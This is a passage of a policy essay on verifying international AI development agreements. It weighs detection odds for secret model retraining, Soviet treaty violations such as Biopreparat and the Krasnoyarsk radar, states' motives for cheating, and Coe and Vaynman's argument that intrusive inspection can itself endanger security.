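At the pace of progress before April 2026, secretly retraining a model to complete cyber tasks twice as long would have given a state a lead of about five months. If a lead that small were decisive, an agreement between equals could not hold at Gan's baseline cost. If a lead had to be a year long to be decisive, cooperation could last about a year, and a cheater might not gain that much by retraining an old model.

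Gan also assumes the cheater has a full national programme whose computing power keeps growing. The hidden project in the AI Futures Project's scenario has about 1/400 of the lawful chips, which by Gan's square-root rule would give it 1/20 of the research capacity. If its stock of chips stayed fixed, it would need ten years to make the progress that all the lawful chips could make in six months, so on this view the others would have plenty of time.

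But that is misleading for a narrow goal. DeepSeek's main RL run for R1-Zero took eight days. Monitoring that takes 18 months on average to find a violation would have about a 1.5% chance of detecting such a run in that time. If the project also spent six months building tasks and graders, and this work was equally visible, the chance would rise to about 29%, slightly below the 32% that deterrence requires. Monitors would therefore depend on signs of preparation or later use, and a penalty would probably have to work as punishment because it would come too late to prevent the gain.

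### Two Soviet violations

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and possession of biological weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme, which involved tens of thousands of people at its height. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Soviet leaders wanted weapons for a major war and feared falling behind in genetic engineering.

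Suspicion of a Soviet biological weapons programme grew after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got detailed evidence only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

The penalty was small. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private while negotiating with him over other arms treaties and the future of Germany. Roberts notes that the two governments later set up a joint process with Russia to secure its compliance. Iklé had predicted such restraint in 1961, warning that an injured state might not want to endanger other policies that seemed more promising.

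The programme may have brought the Soviet Union almost nothing, even though it lasted nearly two decades. The state never used the weapons in war, and a secret weapon can't frighten an enemy who doesn't know about it. The programme might still look worthwhile under the break-even formula, because D was long and L turned out to be low.

The case also suggests that a large secret can last longer than simple arithmetic implies. If each of 10,000 staff had a 0.1% chance of exposing the programme in a given year, someone would almost certainly have exposed it within a year. Soviet staff worked in a closed country, and many knew only their own part of the work.

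The Krasnoyarsk radar is nearly the opposite case. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one deep inside Siberia, facing across its own land. The radar would have closed a gap in the Soviet warning system, and the usual explanation for the site is that a lawful radar in the far north would have cost more and taken longer to build.

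American satellites found the radar in 1983, while it was under construction. The Soviet government first claimed that it was for tracking objects in space. The United States made removal of the radar a condition for a new treaty on strategic weapons, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation. The Soviet Union dismantled the radar before it entered service.

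Americans disagreed about the importance of the missile-tracking radar. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counts it among the most serious Soviet violations and argues that such violations had often been militarily significant. Others thought the radar would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. Either way, the project seems unlikely to have passed the break-even test. Satellites were certain to photograph a building that size, so the planners must have expected the excuse to work or the penalty to be mild, or else they never applied the test.

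A cluster of 1,000 chips in an ordinary building would be more like a Biopreparat laboratory than the radar, because it is small and looks like lawful activity. A project with 500,000 H100s would draw hundreds of megawatts, which would make it more like the radar.

### Motives outside the formula

Fear that the other side was cheating seems to have driven part of the Soviet biological programme. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed it. A state that suspects its rival of cheating also takes a risk by complying, because it might be the only one that does.

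The decision to cheat may also be made by a ministry or laboratory that gets the budget and prestige of a secret programme, while the whole country bears any sanctions. National leaders may not even know the full facts. Shevardnadze said that it had taken the Soviet leadership years to establish them about the Krasnoyarsk radar.

Even a state that is caught may not be penalised. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* reports that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to do nothing about Soviet violations, even if it detected them, for lack of military means or political will. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, similarly claims that American governments tend to keep observing an agreement long after their opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process.

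Each of these motives can change the result of the earlier example a good deal:

| Change to the example | Edge must last longer than |
|---|---|
| None | 14 months |
| The cheater thinks a penalty would follow only half of the time | 8 months |
| The cheater sees a 25% chance that its rival is cheating, and falling behind would cost it 40 | 4 months |
| The agency that decides bears only a tenth of the penalty | 3.2 months |

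An agency could therefore find a four-month edge attractive when the state as a whole would lose heavily from it.

Weak evidence makes a penalty less likely. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many friendly governments. Roberts thinks the episode damaged American credibility for years, although he adds that some governments find it easier to dispute evidence than to act on it. Evidence of secret retraining would be easy to dispute, because the model's owner could credit good results to better prompts or more attempts, and the accusers might have to reveal an intelligence source to prove otherwise.

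In an agreement with many members, some will have little reason to help enforce it. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's. Similarly, if secret retraining made a state better at judging one neighbour's missiles, that might worry only that neighbour.

### When monitoring is itself a danger

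Better monitoring would raise the chance of exposure, but states that both want a freeze often don't agree on as much monitoring as they need. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the reason that access that shows a state is complying can also show an enemy where to attack it or how weak it is.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, a secret effort to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. A deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and S is the part of that saving the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the arming state complies if:

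(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × gain from arming − k

The bracket on the left is the chance that the deal ends because the state either arms successfully or gets caught. Suppose λ is 10%, the gain is 60, k is 1 and S is 10. The right-hand side is then 5, and detection has to work at least 44% of the time. If satellites and spies can catch the state that often, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, a deal requires the arming state to let inspectors in.

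With too much access, the watching state also learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If in this example that happens once inspections can detect 30% of attempts, no level of inspection satisfies both states, and they make no deal.

Without this danger, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state would learn of a violation at once and respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. Their result differs from Gan's largely because they treat the budget for inspections as negligible, while in Gan's game the cost of inspections ends cooperation. Gan acknowledges leaving out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman study, but a real agreement would involve both that risk and the cost of inspections.

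This problem contributed to the Iraq war of 2003. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government thought the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections never reassured the outside world. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but did not limit armies or air forces, because those limits would have required inspections.

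Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst for small, quick activities that resemble permitted work and take place near other secrets. They compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which needs a few large plants, with a ban on turning the material into bombs, which a state could do quickly at many military bases. Retraining an old model is more like building the bomb than producing the material, because it needs far fewer chips for a much shorter time than training a large new one. Much of an RL run also consists of generating text, as a data centre does when it serves ordinary users. Inspectors might have to look at the work itself to tell the two apart, and in a government data centre that work could be intelligence analysis.

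In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that efforts to solve this problem can make it worse. A state that fears spying releases less data about its chips. The other side is then less certain that the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand more access. AI tools that help inspectors spot a forbidden training run can also extract other secrets from the same data. Daley proposes that monitoring should reveal only whether a state has complied, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected. He calls it a conjecture that this could succeed against a hostile government.

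Governments also make a political decision about how much access is enough. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that neither side based its number on a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspections.

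Daley then considers whether states would want monitoring. Under the deal he has in mind, the United States and China would declare and monitor their large training runs without freezing development. He thinks this could appeal to both if neither expects a small temporary lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead would be durable and decisive, the leading country would have no incentive to take part, because early warning would help its rival catch up.

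For a freeze with a shared base model, this argument depends on how long each government expects a gain from retraining to last. If governments think rivals would match any gain within months, they give up little by accepting inspectors. But a government with unusual data, or a skilled team that its rivals lack, might expect to stay ahead for years. It would then have a reason to press for weak monitoring during the negotiations, before it had broken any rule, and it could cite the real risk of espionage in its defense.
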